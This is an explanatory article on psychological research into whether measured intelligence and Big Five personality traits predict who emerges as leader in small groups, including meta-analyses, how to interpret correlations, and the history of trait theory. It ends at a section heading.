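# Do Intelligence and Personality Predict Who Becomes a Leader? The Meta-Analytic Evidence and What It Says About Intelligence and Power

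## What leader emergence is and how a correlation with it is read

Leader emergence is the process by which a group comes to see one of its members as its leader. Psychologists have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly by giving a task to a handful of strangers and asking them afterwards who led. They also test the same people's intelligence and personality, and check whether high scorers tend to be the ones the group names.

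If intelligence brings power, the people in charge should be the most intelligent, but in most offices and parliaments they don't appear to be. Some participants in debates about advanced AI go further and conclude that greater intelligence confers little power. In the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004), management professor Timothy Judge said that intelligence is among the best predictors of how well people do their work but a much poorer predictor of how well they lead. He was presenting *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), which combined 151 independent samples and found a correlation of .21 between intelligence and leadership, or .27 after a further statistical correction. Whether .21 is large or small depends on what the researchers counted as leadership and on how one reads a correlation.

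### Emergence, effectiveness and position

"Leadership" covers at least three things that researchers can measure. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* (Härtel, Hoch and Back, 2024) defines emergence as becoming influential in a group, which means appearing leaderlike, taking on responsibility and stepping into the role. Effectiveness is how well a person then steers the group towards its goals and keeps its members satisfied. The study measures both by how group members see the person. Other researchers judge effectiveness by results, such as a team's sales or output, so a popular leader with poor results will be rated well by group members but score badly on output.

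A leadership position is a formal post, such as manager, chief executive or member of parliament. People get such posts by being appointed or elected, or by founding the firm, and they hold them whether or not the people below them regard them as leaders.

In an invented example, Anna runs a hospital pharmacy, so she holds a leadership position. She is also effective in it, as dispensing errors have halved since she took over and her staff rate her highly. On a training day, the hospital seats her with seven strangers from other departments and gives them a budget to cut. Anna says little, and a surgeon takes the pen. When the organisers ask everyone who led, six people name the surgeon and nobody names Anna, so her emergence score is zero. A researcher correlating intelligence with leadership would record a very different leadership score for Anna depending on whether they measured her position,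 her effectiveness or her emergence.

Emergence also comes in degrees. *The Emergence of Individual and Collective Leadership in Task Groups* (Paunova, 2015) describes a process that ends in peer recognition, which more than one member of a group can receive. Paunova cites work from the 1950s by Robert Bales and his colleagues, who thought that a leaderless group could produce two leaders, one who drove the task and one whom everybody liked best. For this reason, researchers usually give every member a leadership score instead of identifying a single leader. Paunova adds that most research on emergence has used groups with no formal leader. Leadership in such groups differs from what people ordinarily mean by power, which is closer to holding a formal position.

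### A leaderless group discussion

This research relies mainly on the leaderless group discussion. Psychologists had been running these discussions for more than sixty years when *Who emerges as a leader?* (Ensari, Riggio and colleagues, 2011) pooled the studies that used them. In the basic format described by Thornton, Rupp and Mueller-Hanson in *Leaderless Group Discussions*, four to six people have a fixed time to solve a problem or make a decision together. In the more common form, they all work towards the same goal. In the other form, each participant has a private goal, such as winning the biggest pay rise for a subordinate, which adds some competition.

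In a typical study, participants take an intelligence test and fill in a personality questionnaire before they meet. The researcher then gives a group a problem to solve in a set time, without appointing a leader or taking part. Afterward, each member evaluates the others, and the researcher combines these evaluations into one leadership score per person and compares it with that person's intelligence and personality scores.

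Real studies vary this a good deal. In *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) tested whether how much people speak determines who is seen as leader, taking into account their intelligence, personality and gender. According to the World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021), they formed 33 groups of four to ten university students and had each group play a military or business simulation, with ten minutes to plan and an hour to play. Every student named one to five people as leaders after the planning and again after the game.

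Gruber, Veidt and Ortner (2018), in *Women Who Emerge as Leaders in Temporarily Assigned Work Groups*, studied a real leadership contest for women in Germany. The contestants worked in groups of seven to twelve on two or three tasks of the kind employers use to assess applicants. After each task, every woman named the three members she found most convincing as leaders, and those with the most nominations won prizes such as travel vouchers. A contestant's emergence score was her total number of nominations. Women in larger groups could score higher, because a woman in a group of twelve could get eleven nominations from the others after each task and a woman in a group of seven only six. The researchers therefore controlled for group size in their main study.

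Researchers commonly measure leader emergence by asking group members to nominate a leader. Another common method is to have each member rate every other member on a numerical scale, then average the scores. Ratings separate a close second from someone who never spoke, a difference that can be lost if members may name only one leader. Researchers can also ask for a vote or a choice. In *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams*, each participant met 12 of 16 others over four sessions, and the researchers modelled whether one participant would choose another as group leader.

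All of these criteria record other people's judgement, often formed after an hour or less, but not whether that judgement was right. The standard design also shows little about how the group reached it. *Putting emergence back in leadership emergence*, by Acton, Foti and colleagues, quotes Stephen Guastello's dry description: after the traits have been measured and the members have talked, "magic happens and a leader emerges". Paunova distinguishes two possible explanations. Members may earn leadership by helping the group, or the group may ascribe it to them because of features such as sex, age or height, and they then contribute more because others already defer to them. Either process, or both, could produce a correlation between intelligence and nominations.

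### Tests of intelligence and of personality

An intelligence test consists of problems with right and wrong answers, usually a mix of vocabulary, arithmetic, logical series and spatial puzzles. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others, so a single total score captures much of the information. The IQ scale sets the population average at 100 and one standard deviation (σ, the usual measure of how widely scores spread) at 15 points, so someone with an IQ of 115 is 1σ above average. Test scores are measured intelligence, which is a separate variable from perceived intelligence, or how clever the other people in the room think someone is.

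Most researchers now describe personality with the Big Five, five broad traits that psychologists identified by looking at which descriptions of people go together. Extraverts are assertive, active and energetic. Agreeable people are sympathetic, kind and warm. Conscientious people are organised and dependable, and people high in openness are curious and drawn to new ideas. Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and lose one's composure; many papers reverse the scale and call it emotional stability. Dominance, the tendency to assert oneself and take charge, usually counts as part of extraversion. The scores mostly come from questionnaires in which people describe themselves. These have no right answers, so the measurement is looser than with an intelligence test.

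### What a correlation of .25 means

A correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. To calculate it, a researcher converts each person's two scores into distances from the average in standard deviations (σ), multiplies the two distances for each person, and averages the products. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts the other exactly.

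Suppose that r between intelligence and emergence is .25, a round figure near the pooled results. The best guess for a person's leadership score is then r times their distance from the average in intelligence:

expected leadership (in σ) = .25 × intelligence (in σ)

Someone with an IQ of 115 is 1σ above average, so the best guess puts them .25σ above average as a leader, at about the 60th percentile. Leadership scores among people with an IQ of 115 vary almost as much as in the whole population (a standard deviation of .97 against 1), and about four in ten of them will be below average as leaders.

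The formula also works in reverse, which explains much of the puzzle. Someone 1σ above average in *leadership* has an expected intelligence only .25σ above average, an IQ of about 104. So leaders are a little brighter than other people on average, but there is no reason to expect them to be the brightest.

A correlation r can be converted into the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people also scores higher as a leader. If both traits follow the bell curve, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. For r = .25 it is 58 percent, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. If the two people differ in intelligence by 2σ, or 30 IQ points, it rises to about 64 percent. In a group of ten, the most intelligent member is the top-scoring leader about 18 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if intelligence were irrelevant.

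Many articles report r² instead, the share of variance that one variable "explains". For r = .25 it is .0625, and a reader who learns that intelligence explains 6 percent of leadership may well conclude that it hardly matters. But variance is an average of *squared* distances, and squaring a fraction makes it smaller. Nobody experiences leadership in squared units. What a person gains from being brighter goes with r itself:

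| r | Expected leadership of someone 1σ above average in intelligence | Chance that the brighter of two people scores higher as a leader | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | +.10σ | 53% | 1% |
| .25 | +.25σ | 58% | 6% |
| .50 | +.50σ | 67% | 25% |
| .75 | +.75σ | 77% | 56% |

Raising a correlation from .25 to .50 doubles the expected advantage and roughly doubles the edge over a coin toss, but it quadruples r². If a leadership score were the sum of sixteen independent, equally strong influences, each would correlate .25 with the total and explain one sixteenth of the variance. Each would look negligible by r², even though together they would explain all of the variance and none would matter more than another.

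A correlation between intelligence and leader emergence does not show that raising someone's intelligence would raise their standing in a group, because a third factor, such as schooling or confidence, may affect both. The correlation also depends on who was in the study. If all the participants are students at one selective university, their intelligence varies less than in the population, and r will usually be lower than in a more varied group. This effect is called range restriction, and some of the published figures are corrected for it.

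### How a meta-analysis pools studies

Single studies of this kind are small, so their results vary widely. If the true correlation is .20, a study with 50 participants can easily find anything from −.07 to .47, depending on who happens to take part. A meta-analysis combines all the studies its authors can find on a question. By convention, k is the number of independent samples and N is the total number of people in them.

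The simplest way to combine correlations from several studies is an average that weights each study by its size. Suppose one study of 50 people found r = .40, another of 100 people found r = .10, and a third of 250 people found r = .20. The weighted mean is (50 × .40 + 100 × .10 + 250 × .20) / 400 = .20, with k = 3 and N = 400. A plain average would be .23, because it gives the smallest study, which has the highest correlation, as much weight as the largest. One study can also yield several correlations, for instance one for each trait, which is how Ensari and her colleagues could draw 196 effect sizes from 45 studies. For this reason, k should count separate samples of people, not the correlations calculated from them.

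Meta-analyses usually report two kinds of interval with the mean, and they are easy to confuse. A confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the *average* correlation. In the three-study example, if every study was estimating the same true value, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about .11 to .29, and more data would narrow it. A credibility interval shows how much the true correlation varies between settings, such as students planning a game and officers in a field exercise. It reflects the variation that remains after the analyst subtracts the scatter expected from small samples alone.

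If a hundred studies of 400 people each again average .20, and the true correlations in different settings have a standard deviation of .10, the 95 percent confidence interval shrinks to about .18 to .22, so the average is hardly in doubt. The credibility interval, which leadership researchers usually report at 80 percent, still runs from .07 to .33, and more studies would not narrow it, because the true correlation differs between settings. It would be above .33 in a tenth of settings and below .07 in another tenth, where the brighter of two people is barely more likely than the other to become the leader.

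## Leadership as a trait: why psychologists abandoned the idea and took it up again

Between about 1950 and 1980, most leadership researchers believed that the setting alone determined who became a leader, because the correlations between traits and leadership were modest and varied from one setting to the next. Psychology textbooks taught that leaders do not differ from other people in any clear way, and the search for leadership traits became slightly disreputable. Researchers who abandoned the search relied on two literature reviews that were much less negative about traits than readers remembered. They also relied on experiments in which groups changed their members or their tasks. About twenty years after the most thorough of these experiments, two psychologists reanalysed its data and found that they supported the trait view instead.

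### What a trait theory claims

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton argued that leaders are extraordinary people who inherit the qualities that make them so. Later researchers defined leader traits much more broadly, as Zaccaro (2007) recounts in *Trait-Based Perspectives of Leadership*. By 1940, one summary of these traits included accuracy in work and moral habits, which people presumably acquire. Zaccaro counts motives, social skills and expertise as traits, provided they are fairly lasting and help someone lead well in different groups.

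*Predictors of leadership* (Antonakis, 2009) defines a trait more strictly, as a measurable psychological or biological characteristic that differs between people, stays fairly stable over time and across situations, and predicts behavior and its outcomes. Intelligence qualifies easily, since different tests give similar results, scores from different occasions agree, and the scores predict how people do at work.

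A trait theory of leadership therefore makes two testable predictions. People who score higher on some trait should lead more often, and a person who leads one group should tend to lead again when the group and the task change. Zero correlations between leadership and every plausible trait would be strong evidence against the theory. The theory would be wrong if people who led one group were no more likely than anyone else to lead a different group at a different task.

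Critics often looked for a trait that separated leaders from everyone else in every situation, and they considered the theory refuted when they found none. A trait that correlates only modestly with leadership cannot pass that test, because in some groups the member who scores highest on it will still rank last as a leader.

### Two reviews and their reputation

According to *Research on Leadership Traits*, Ralph Stogdill's 1948 review covered more than 124 studies from 1904 to 1947 and found that leaders differed from other group members in intelligence, alertness, insight, responsibility, initiative, persistence, self-confidence and sociability. Sociability is part of what psychologists now call extraversion. The list does not include dominance by name, though initiative comes close. Stogdill also thought that a leader's intelligence mattered only within limits set by the group's average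 intelligence.

Stogdill's review is famous for the remark that someone who leads in one situation will not necessarily lead in another. Zaccaro notes that he has never seen anyone cite the rest of the passage. In it, Stogdill asks whether leadership must then be haphazard and unpredictable, and answers "Not at all." He writes that the studies that best showed the influence of the situation also supplied the strongest evidence that people's tendency to lead, or not to lead, is persistent and fairly stable. In 1974 he reviewed 163 newer studies and again listed leaders' characteristics, this time ten, including a drive for responsibility and originality in solving problems.

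The other review came from Mann (1959), who searched the literature from 1900 to October 1957. According to *Leadership Attributes*, a teaching summary, he reviewed more than 1,400 findings on personality and leadership in small groups and found that leaders were strong in intelligence, masculinity, adjustment, dominance, extraversion and conservatism. Mann himself wrote that a number of relationships between personality and leadership status "appear to be well established".

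In 1986, the psychologists Robert Lord, Christy De Vader and George Alliger went back to his tallies and made clearer how one-sided some of his results were. *A New Approach to the Study of Emergent Leadership* (Smith, 1995) reports that 99 percent of the statistically significant results for intelligence were positive, as were 92 percent of those for masculinity and 71 percent of those for dominance. If a trait had nothing to do with leadership, about half of its significant results should have been negative.

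Textbook authors nevertheless treated the two reviews as settling the question. Robert Baron and Donn Byrne still wrote in 1987 that leaders "do not differ from followers in clear and easily recognized ways". Frank Landy's 1985 textbook described the early reviews as showing "no relationship between personality factors and leadership effectiveness". But the reviews had found relationships, and Stogdill and Mann had studied who attains leadership status in a group, not how effective leaders are.

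### Why a real correlation looked like none

Part of the explanation is how reviewers summed up small studies before meta-analysis. They tended to count how many had found a statistically significant result, meaning one so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time.

Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and leader emergence is .25 everywhere, and a hundred researchers each test it on 30 people. In a study of that size, a correlation has to reach about .36 to be statistically significant, so only about 26 of the researchers will find a significant relationship. About nine will find a negative correlation. A reviewer who counts successes and failures will see nearly three failures for every success, and several negative correlations, even though all hundred researchers studied the same real effect.

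Almost none of the hundred studies, however, would find a significant *negative* correlation. The direction of the significant results is therefore informative even when most results are not significant. Mann's results for intelligence are what we would expect from a real effect that small studies often miss. The 71 percent for dominance is harder to interpret, because it could come from a much weaker relationship or from one that reverses in some groups or with some questionnaires.

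Researchers also measured personality inconsistently. Mann found more than 500 different measures, fewer than a quarter of which had been used in more than one study. House and Aditya (1997), in *The Social Scientific Study of Leadership*, blame the lack of any well-supported theory of personality at the time, which left each researcher to pick traits more or less at will. Even when two researchers studied the same trait, they usually measured it differently, and they published little about how good their measures were. An unreliable measure pulls a correlation towards zero because some of the differences between people's scores are noise. Two researchers could therefore get correlations of .30 and .05 for "dominance" simply because they used different questionnaires.

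Zaccaro doubts that the evidence alone drove the change of mind. Social psychologists had moved into leadership research from the mid-1930s, bringing Kurt Lewin's principle that behaviour depends on both the person and the environment, though they were mostly interested in the environment. Research programmes at Ohio State University and the University of Michigan then shifted attention to what leaders do. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) later combined traits and behaviours in one model, which explained at least 31 percent of the variance in each of four measures of leadership effectiveness. The behaviours tended to explain more than the traits. But the model covers how well people lead once they are leaders, so it doesn't show who becomes one.

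Industrial psychologists, who had to advise companies on whom to promote, never quite gave up on traits. In a long-term study of managers published in 1974, Douglas Bray, Richard Campbell and Donald Grant linked intelligence, achievement motivation and interpersonal and administrative skills to how high a manager later rose. Zaccaro thinks such work had little influence on the rest of the field because the researchers rarely offered a theory of why a given trait should matter.

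### Changing the group and the task

A rotation design tests whether the same people keep emerging as leaders, and the researcher doesn't have to know which trait matters. The researcher runs a leaderless group several times and changes the members, the task or both between rounds. After each round, the members rate one another or nominate leaders, and the researcher compares each person's scores across rounds.

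When someone leads a second time, this suggests a trait only if both the other group members and the task have changed. If Ben leads three people in building a model bridge and then leads the same three in writing a poem, they may simply have got used to following him. If he instead leads three new people in building another bridge, he may be leading again because he knows about bridges.

Several researchers ran such experiments between 1947 and 1962, and they mostly concluded that people who led in one situation did not tend to lead in others. Zaccaro dismisses all but one of these experiments because the researchers varied only the group or only the task. But keeping the same group or the same task should make leadership seem more stable than it is, so it can't easily explain why the researchers found so little stability. Poor measurement, which Zaccaro also mentions, is a more plausible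 explanation.

The exception is Dean Barnlund's 1962 experiment. He randomly assigned 25 people to groups and had them solve motor, artistic, mathematical, literary, social and spatial problems. After each stage, the participants nominated leaders for a second round of a similar activity. Barnlund used these nominations to give each person a status score for each kind of problem, then correlated the scores between tasks. He concluded that leadership depends on the situation, and that changes in the task and in group membership both affect it.

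With only 25 people, though, a single correlation is very imprecise. If the true correlation between someone's leadership on two tasks were .50, Barnlund could easily have observed anything from .13 to .75. In 1983 David Kenny and Stephen Zaccaro reanalysed his data with the Social Relations Model, which Kenny had developed for ratings within groups. The model separates how group members in general see a person from the quirks of individual raters and of particular pairs of people. Kenny and Zaccaro estimated that between 49 and 82 percent of the variance in leader emergence came from stable characteristics of the person who emerged as leader.

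These percentages can be turned into something easier to picture. Treat a person's leadership score in any one round as the sum of a stable part, which they bring to every group, and a part peculiar to that round:

score in one round = stable part + part due to that round

If the stable part accounts for a share *s* of the variance, and the other parts are unrelated from round to round, then the scores from any two rounds correlate at exactly *s*. By Kenny and Zaccaro's estimates, that correlation is between .49 and .82. This means that if one of two randomly chosen people scores higher as a leader, the chance that the same person also scores higher after both move to new groups with a new task is between 66 and 81 percent. It would be 50 percent if leadership depended only on the situation.

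The range is wide, and one experiment with 25 participants is weak evidence for overturning a consensus. But in 1991 Zaccaro, Roseanne Foti and Kenny ran a new experiment that varied both the task and the group's membership, and the same people again tended to emerge as leaders. At least for short tasks in small experimental groups, little evidence now supports the claim that people who lead in one situation are no more likely than others to lead in the next.

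### Which trait is responsible

Kenny and Zaccaro warned that their analysis "in no way illuminates what personality trait" produces the stability. It could be intelligence, dominance, or a habit of speaking first. It need not be a psychological trait, because a man's height and deep voice also stay the same from group to group. If groups defer to such features, he will repeatedly emerge as leader, and this will appear in the model as an effect of the person.

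Intelligence can account for only part of the stability. If it correlates .25 with a person's score in a single round, its correlation with the stable part of that score is .25 divided by the square root of *s*, because the stable part excludes the chance element of the round. With Kenny and Zaccaro's two estimates of *s*, this gives between .28 and .36. So even if one could average away all the effects of particular tasks and groups, most of the lasting difference between people who lead and people who don't would come from something other than intelligence.

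Zaccaro, Foti and Kenny saw self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to the situation, as a possible explanation for how one person can lead in situations that demand quite different behaviour. They found a relation between self-monitoring and leader emergence, and so did Rueb and Foti in a later experiment, but Walsh found none in 1992, as *The predictive value of psychological type and self-monitoring on leadership* (1995) reports.

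Leadership may also depend on a combination of traits rather than any single one. Smith tested this in groups of four, measuring intelligence, dominance and general self-efficacy (a person's belief that they can handle whatever comes up). All three were associated with emerging as a leader. People high in all three emerged significantly more often than everyone else, and people low in all three significantly less often. This is only weak evidence that the combination itself matters, since the same ranking would appear if each trait added its own small advantage.

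A study of military officers by Kemp and colleagues, which Zaccaro describes, fits the idea better. Officers high in three abilities (thinking about their own thinking, tolerating ambiguity and reading social situations) did better than the rest in a three-day decision-making simulation. Officers low in only one or two of these did no better than those low in all three, though they would be expected to if the effects of the abilities simply added up. Zaccaro concludes that great intelligence is useless to a leader who lacks the social capacity to get solutions carried out. The officers were scored on performance, so the study is only weak evidence about whom a group would have picked as leader.

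### The 1986 reanalysis

In 1986, Lord, De Vader and Alliger applied validity generalisation, a form of meta-analysis, to Mann's data. Personnel psychologists had developed the method to find out whether a test that predicts job performance in one company will also do so in others. The analyst works out how much the correlations would vary because of small samples, unreliable measures and range restriction. Only variation beyond that amount suggests that the true correlation differs between settings.

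Lord and his colleagues found that intelligence, dominance and masculinity-femininity were significantly related to being seen as a leader. Masculinity-femininity is an old questionnaire scale that measures how closely a person's answers resemble those typical of men or of women. Adjustment fell just short of significance. They did not single out extraversion, although Mann had included it among the traits of leaders and it is the strongest predictor in later work.

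They also concluded that methodological differences could explain most of the variation between studies. If so, psychologists might not need theories in which the traits that make someone look like a leader depend on the situation. This conclusion reversed the lesson that most psychologists had taken from Stogdill and Mann. It was bold, because with so few studies it is hard to tell real differences between settings from noise.

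Their other argument has held up better. They pointed out that the studies in these reviews measured leadership by peer ratings, observers' ratings or nominations in groups without a formal leader, so the findings concerned whom people perceive as a leader. Later textbook writers had applied them to how well leaders perform, probably because Mann used the word "performance" in his title. Lord and his colleagues expected intelligence to matter for perception in particular, since people seem to recognise leaders by comparing them with a prototype, a mental picture in which intelligence is prominent.

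A trait can affect whether someone is seen as a leader without affecting how well they lead, or the reverse. Antonakis describes two routes from a trait to leadership. The trait may give someone skills that help a group, or observers may merely believe that it does and choose the person on that basis. Someone who emerges as a leader in the second way may not lead well, although being chosen may build their confidence and so make them more effective. Antonakis also allows that a trait may help people lead well but not be one that voters or colleagues look for, so that those who have it fail to emerge.

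For intelligence, Lord and his colleagues averaged only 18 correlations. The mean was .37, which rose to .50 after they corrected for weaknesses in the measures and samples. The corrected figure did much to make the trait approach respectable again, but with so few correlations, a handful of unusual studies could have pulled the average up. When Judge and his co-authors pooled 151 samples in 2004, their estimate was roughly half of .50.

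## Measured intelligence and who emerges as leader

The estimate that replaced .50 comes from *Intelligence and leadership*, by Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies, which combined 151 samples from 96 sources, covering 40,652 people. The observed correlation between intelligence and leadership across all the samples was .17. But that average combines many kinds of study, and fewer than half of the samples compare test scores with emerging as a leader.

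### What went into the average

A sample qualified if it had measures of both people's intelligence and their leadership, either emergence or effectiveness. Intelligence could be measured by a written test or by other people's ratings of how clever someone was, and tests and ratings were analysed both separately and together. The samples include students and people at work, and come from both published and unpublished studies.

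The samples average about 270 people, far more than a researcher can usually bring into a laboratory in groups of four. Large samples from armies or companies presumably include many of the participants and so weigh heavily in the average result.

Judge and his co-authors then corrected the .17 for the unreliability of the measures, which raised it to .21. Correcting for range restriction as well gave .27, the estimate for the whole population. Among colleagues in an engineering firm, where hiring has already removed most people with low scores, .21 is the better estimate.

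The 80 percent credibility interval around .27 runs from .05 to .48, so the true correlation seems to vary widely between settings. At .48, the brighter of two people has about a 66 percent chance of scoring higher on leadership, and at .05 the chance is 52 percent. The interval implies that the true correlations have a standard deviation of about .17. If they follow a bell curve, brighter people would be slightly less likely to lead in about one setting in twenty.

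The average itself is much more certain. It is based on 151 samples and is unlikely to be wrong by more than about .03, so a few more studies would hardly change it.

### Emerging as leader and leading well

Judge and his co-authors also split the results for written tests by what each study's researchers had counted as leadership. In the table, "objective" effectiveness means effectiveness judged by a group's results.

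| Written test of intelligence compared with | Samples (k) | Corrected for unreliable measures | Also corrected for range restriction | Chance that the brighter of two people scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging as leader | 65 | .19 | .25 | 58% |
| Rated effectiveness | 64 | .15 | .17 | 55% |
| Objective effectiveness | 14 | .25 | .33 | 61% |

Only the row for emergence is directly about who becomes a leader. Its value of .25 reflects whom other people saw as a leader, not whether they chose well or whether that person ever held a formal post.

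The correlation also doesn't account for motivation. An intelligent person who doesn't want to lead and one who tries to lead but is ignored both get a low emergence score. If intelligent people were often reluctant to lead, the correlation could be modest even if groups valued intelligence highly. It also doesn't control for personality, so it doesn't show how intelligence compares with extraversion among people who differ in both.

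The table is weak evidence that groups undervalue intelligence. Intelligence seems to correlate more strongly with objective effectiveness (.33) than with being chosen as leader (.25) or being rated highly (.17), but the .33 comes from only 14 samples. If their true correlations vary as widely as those in the whole collection, it could easily be off by .10 in either direction. Judge, Colbert and Ilies concluded that intelligence correlated equally well with objective and perceptual measures of leadership. A meta-analysis with a hundred samples that measured results might show whether the difference is real.

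### Why the estimate fell by half

The raw correlations also fell, from .37 in 1986 to .17 in 2004, so the corrections are not responsible for the drop. Judge and his co-authors offered three other reasons: they had many more studies, the 1986 analysis had accepted school grades as a measure of intelligence, and it had combined ratings of intelligence with test scores.

If the 18 correlations in the 1986 meta-analysis were a random draw from the settings that Judge and his co-authors later covered, with 50 people in each study, their corrected average should fall between about .14 and .40 95% of the time. The average of .50 is well above that range, so the 18 studies were probably unusual in some way, and chance variation in a small set of studies doesn't explain the gap on its own.

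School grades depend on intelligence, but also on effort, attendance and getting on with teachers, some of which probably help a person to lead. Classmates also tend to know who gets good marks, but almost nobody knows a classmate's score on an intelligence test. A correlation between grades and leadership may therefore partly reflect reputation.

Ratings are the more serious problem. The 2004 analysis confirmed that leadership correlates more strongly with perceived intelligence than with tested intelligence. If the same people rate who is clever and who led, a good impression of someone will raise both ratings. How much this inflated the 1986 average depends on how many of the 18 correlations came from ratings. If ratings were the only cause, and tests really correlate .25 with emergence, half of the 18 would have had to come from ratings that correlated .75 with leadership. That seems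 like a lot, so more than one of the three reasons probably contributed. With so few correlations, nobody can say how much each did.

### Stress and directive leaders

Judge, Colbert and Ilies also used their samples to test cognitive resource theory, which the psychologist Fred Fiedler developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, a leader's intelligence helps the group only if the leader tells the group what to do and has enough attention to think about the task, which a leader anxious about a hostile boss or an approaching disaster doesn't have.

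The results fitted both parts. The correlation between intelligence and leadership was about .33 when leaders were under little stress and about zero when they were under high stress. Intelligence was correlated with leadership only among directive leaders, who give instructions and set out how the work will be done.

These results come from only a handful of the 151 samples, because few researchers recorded how stressed or how directive the leaders were. An average from, say, five samples could easily be wrong by .15 or more. Chance alone would not often produce a gap as large as the one between .33 and zero. But nobody randomly assigned leaders to stress across the studies, so the studies of stressed leaders may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as the kind of work or how the researchers judged leadership.

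Cognitive resource theory is also about people who are already in charge. It predicts how much a leader's intelligence helps the group, so it applies more naturally to effectiveness than to emergence. Still, part of it carries over to a group of strangers. Even the member with the best idea has to voice it to get credit, so it matters whether intelligent people speak up and whether others follow when they do.

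### Trying to lead and being followed

In her University of Göttingen doctoral dissertation, *Emergence of Leadership*, Prüfer (2019) separately counted how often each person tried to lead and how often the group went along. She recorded behaviour because ratings may reflect the raters' ideas of what a leader is like more than what a person did.

Prüfer ran two experiments with groups of four, almost all of them students. In one, 98 groups answered 15 estimation questions, such as how tall the person in a picture was, each with four possible answers. She chose hard questions whose answers nobody could prove on the spot. A student who wanted to lead on a question went to the screen, proposed an answer and explained it. The other three then voted to accept or reject it, and the answer stood if at least two accepted it. The group earned one euro for accepting a right answer and 25 cents for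 rejecting a wrong one, but didn't learn which answers were right.

In the other experiment, 95 groups answered 12 questions about surviving in the wilderness, such as whether to keep one's boots and pack on when fording a fast river. The procedure was similar, except that the group could discuss each proposal before voting. All the students had taken six parts of a standard German intelligence test, covering words, numbers and shapes, and had filled in many personality questionnaires. Prüfer also measured their height and testosterone, and their body shape with a 3D scanner.

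Averaged over the two experiments, the correlations were:

| | Number of answers proposed | Share of proposals accepted | Ratings as a leader afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested intelligence | .14 | .13 | .18 |
| Extraversion | .13 | −.03 | .31 |

Intelligence was associated with both trying to lead and succeeding, and extraversion only with trying. The pattern held when Prüfer analyzed 23 traits and physical features together. All else equal, a student one standard deviation more intelligent than the group average proposed an answer on about 28 percent of the questions, compared with 25 percent for an average member. Extraversion had an equally large effect on proposing. In the estimation groups, the others accepted a proposal from the more intelligent student with a probability of about 75 percent, compared with 71 percent for an average member. Intelligence was the only one of the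 23 characteristics that predicted acceptance.

Students also rated beforehand how good they were at such questions. Those who rated themselves highly came forward more often, but other group members were no more willing to accept their answers. Self-rated competence correlated only .08 with tested intelligence, so confident students were little more likely than others to be intelligent. In these groups, the intelligent students were more successful at persuading others than the confident ones.

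These effects are small partly because much of the variation in who proposed an answer was chance. In the estimation groups, the most active member proposed 6.4 answers on average and the least active 1.4. If the groups had drawn lots for each question, the averages would have been 5.8 and 1.9. By a rough calculation, such a lottery would produce nearly two thirds of the variance in the estimation groups and almost three quarters in the survival groups. The correlation between intelligence and a person's lasting readiness to step forward would then be around .25 instead of .14. It would be somewhat lower if the students took turns, because turn-taking produces less chance variation than a lottery.

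Groups may have accepted the proposals of intelligent members because those members were right more often. Prüfer controlled for the average accuracy of each student's proposals, and intelligence still predicted acceptance. She suggests that the intelligent students explained their answers more convincingly. However, most students proposed only three or four answers, too few for the average to be a good measure of their judgement. Intelligence may therefore still have predicted acceptance because intelligent students were right more often.

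Groups accepted 77 percent of all proposals, which left little variation in success for any trait to explain. Prüfer warns that this made effects hard to detect, and that students might have rejected more answers if they had voted in private. The design may therefore partly explain why extraversion was not linked to success. But the data limit how strong such a link could have been in these groups. With about 630 students in the comparison, the true correlation with acceptance probably lay between −.11 and .05 for extraversion and between .05 and .21 for intelligence.

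The survival groups give weaker support than the estimation groups. Taken alone, they showed no significant effect of intelligence on the number of proposals once Prüfer adjusted for the number of traits she was testing. The effect was in the same direction as in the estimation groups but about half as large. Extraversion did no better. The difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant, so the survival groups don't contradict the estimation groups, but they hardly count as independent confirmation.

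Whether extraversion or intelligence better predicts leadership depends on how leadership is measured. After the task, students rated everyone in the group, themselves included, on how much they had appeared as a leader. Extraversion predicted these ratings much better than intelligence did (.31 versus .18). Intelligence was a slightly better predictor of the number of proposals made and accepted, which is closer to actual influence. Perhaps the raters gave extraverts credit for looking like leaders. Extraverts may also have led in ways that Prüfer did not count, such as encouraging others, though the estimation groups left little room for that and extraverts still received higher ratings there. Or they may have raised their scores by rating themselves generously, since each person's own rating made up a quarter of the score.

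Prüfer's groups stood to earn money for the right answer, so members had a reason to listen to whoever seemed most likely to know it. Intelligence may bring less influence in meetings where nobody will check the decision or where members want different things.

### Pooled estimates since 2011

Prüfer lists the 2011 meta-analysis by Ensari and colleagues among the work that links intelligence to emergence. No later meta-analysis of tested intelligence and leader emergence appears to exist. The most recent large meta-analysis on emergence, *Personality and leadership* (Javalagi, Newman and Li, 2024), covers 120 samples and 32,579 people, but it is about personality. For intelligence, the 2004 estimate of .25 is still the best available, though it is more than twenty years old.

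Estimates of how well intelligence predicts job performance have fallen in that time. When Judge described intelligence as a much poorer predictor of leadership than of work performance, the accepted correlation between intelligence and job performance was .51, from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review. In 2022, Paul Sackett and his colleagues re-examined the meta-analyses of twentieth-century data and arrived at .31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) put the figure at .22 for data from this century.

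These numbers are only roughly comparable with the leadership figures because the analysts did not all make the same corrections. Even so, the contrast Judge drew has mostly disappeared. On current estimates, intelligence test scores predict who emerges as a leader about as well as they predict job performance. The leadership estimate might also fall with newer data, since every sample behind the .25 dates from 2004 or earlier.

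## Being seen as intelligent and matching the image of a leader

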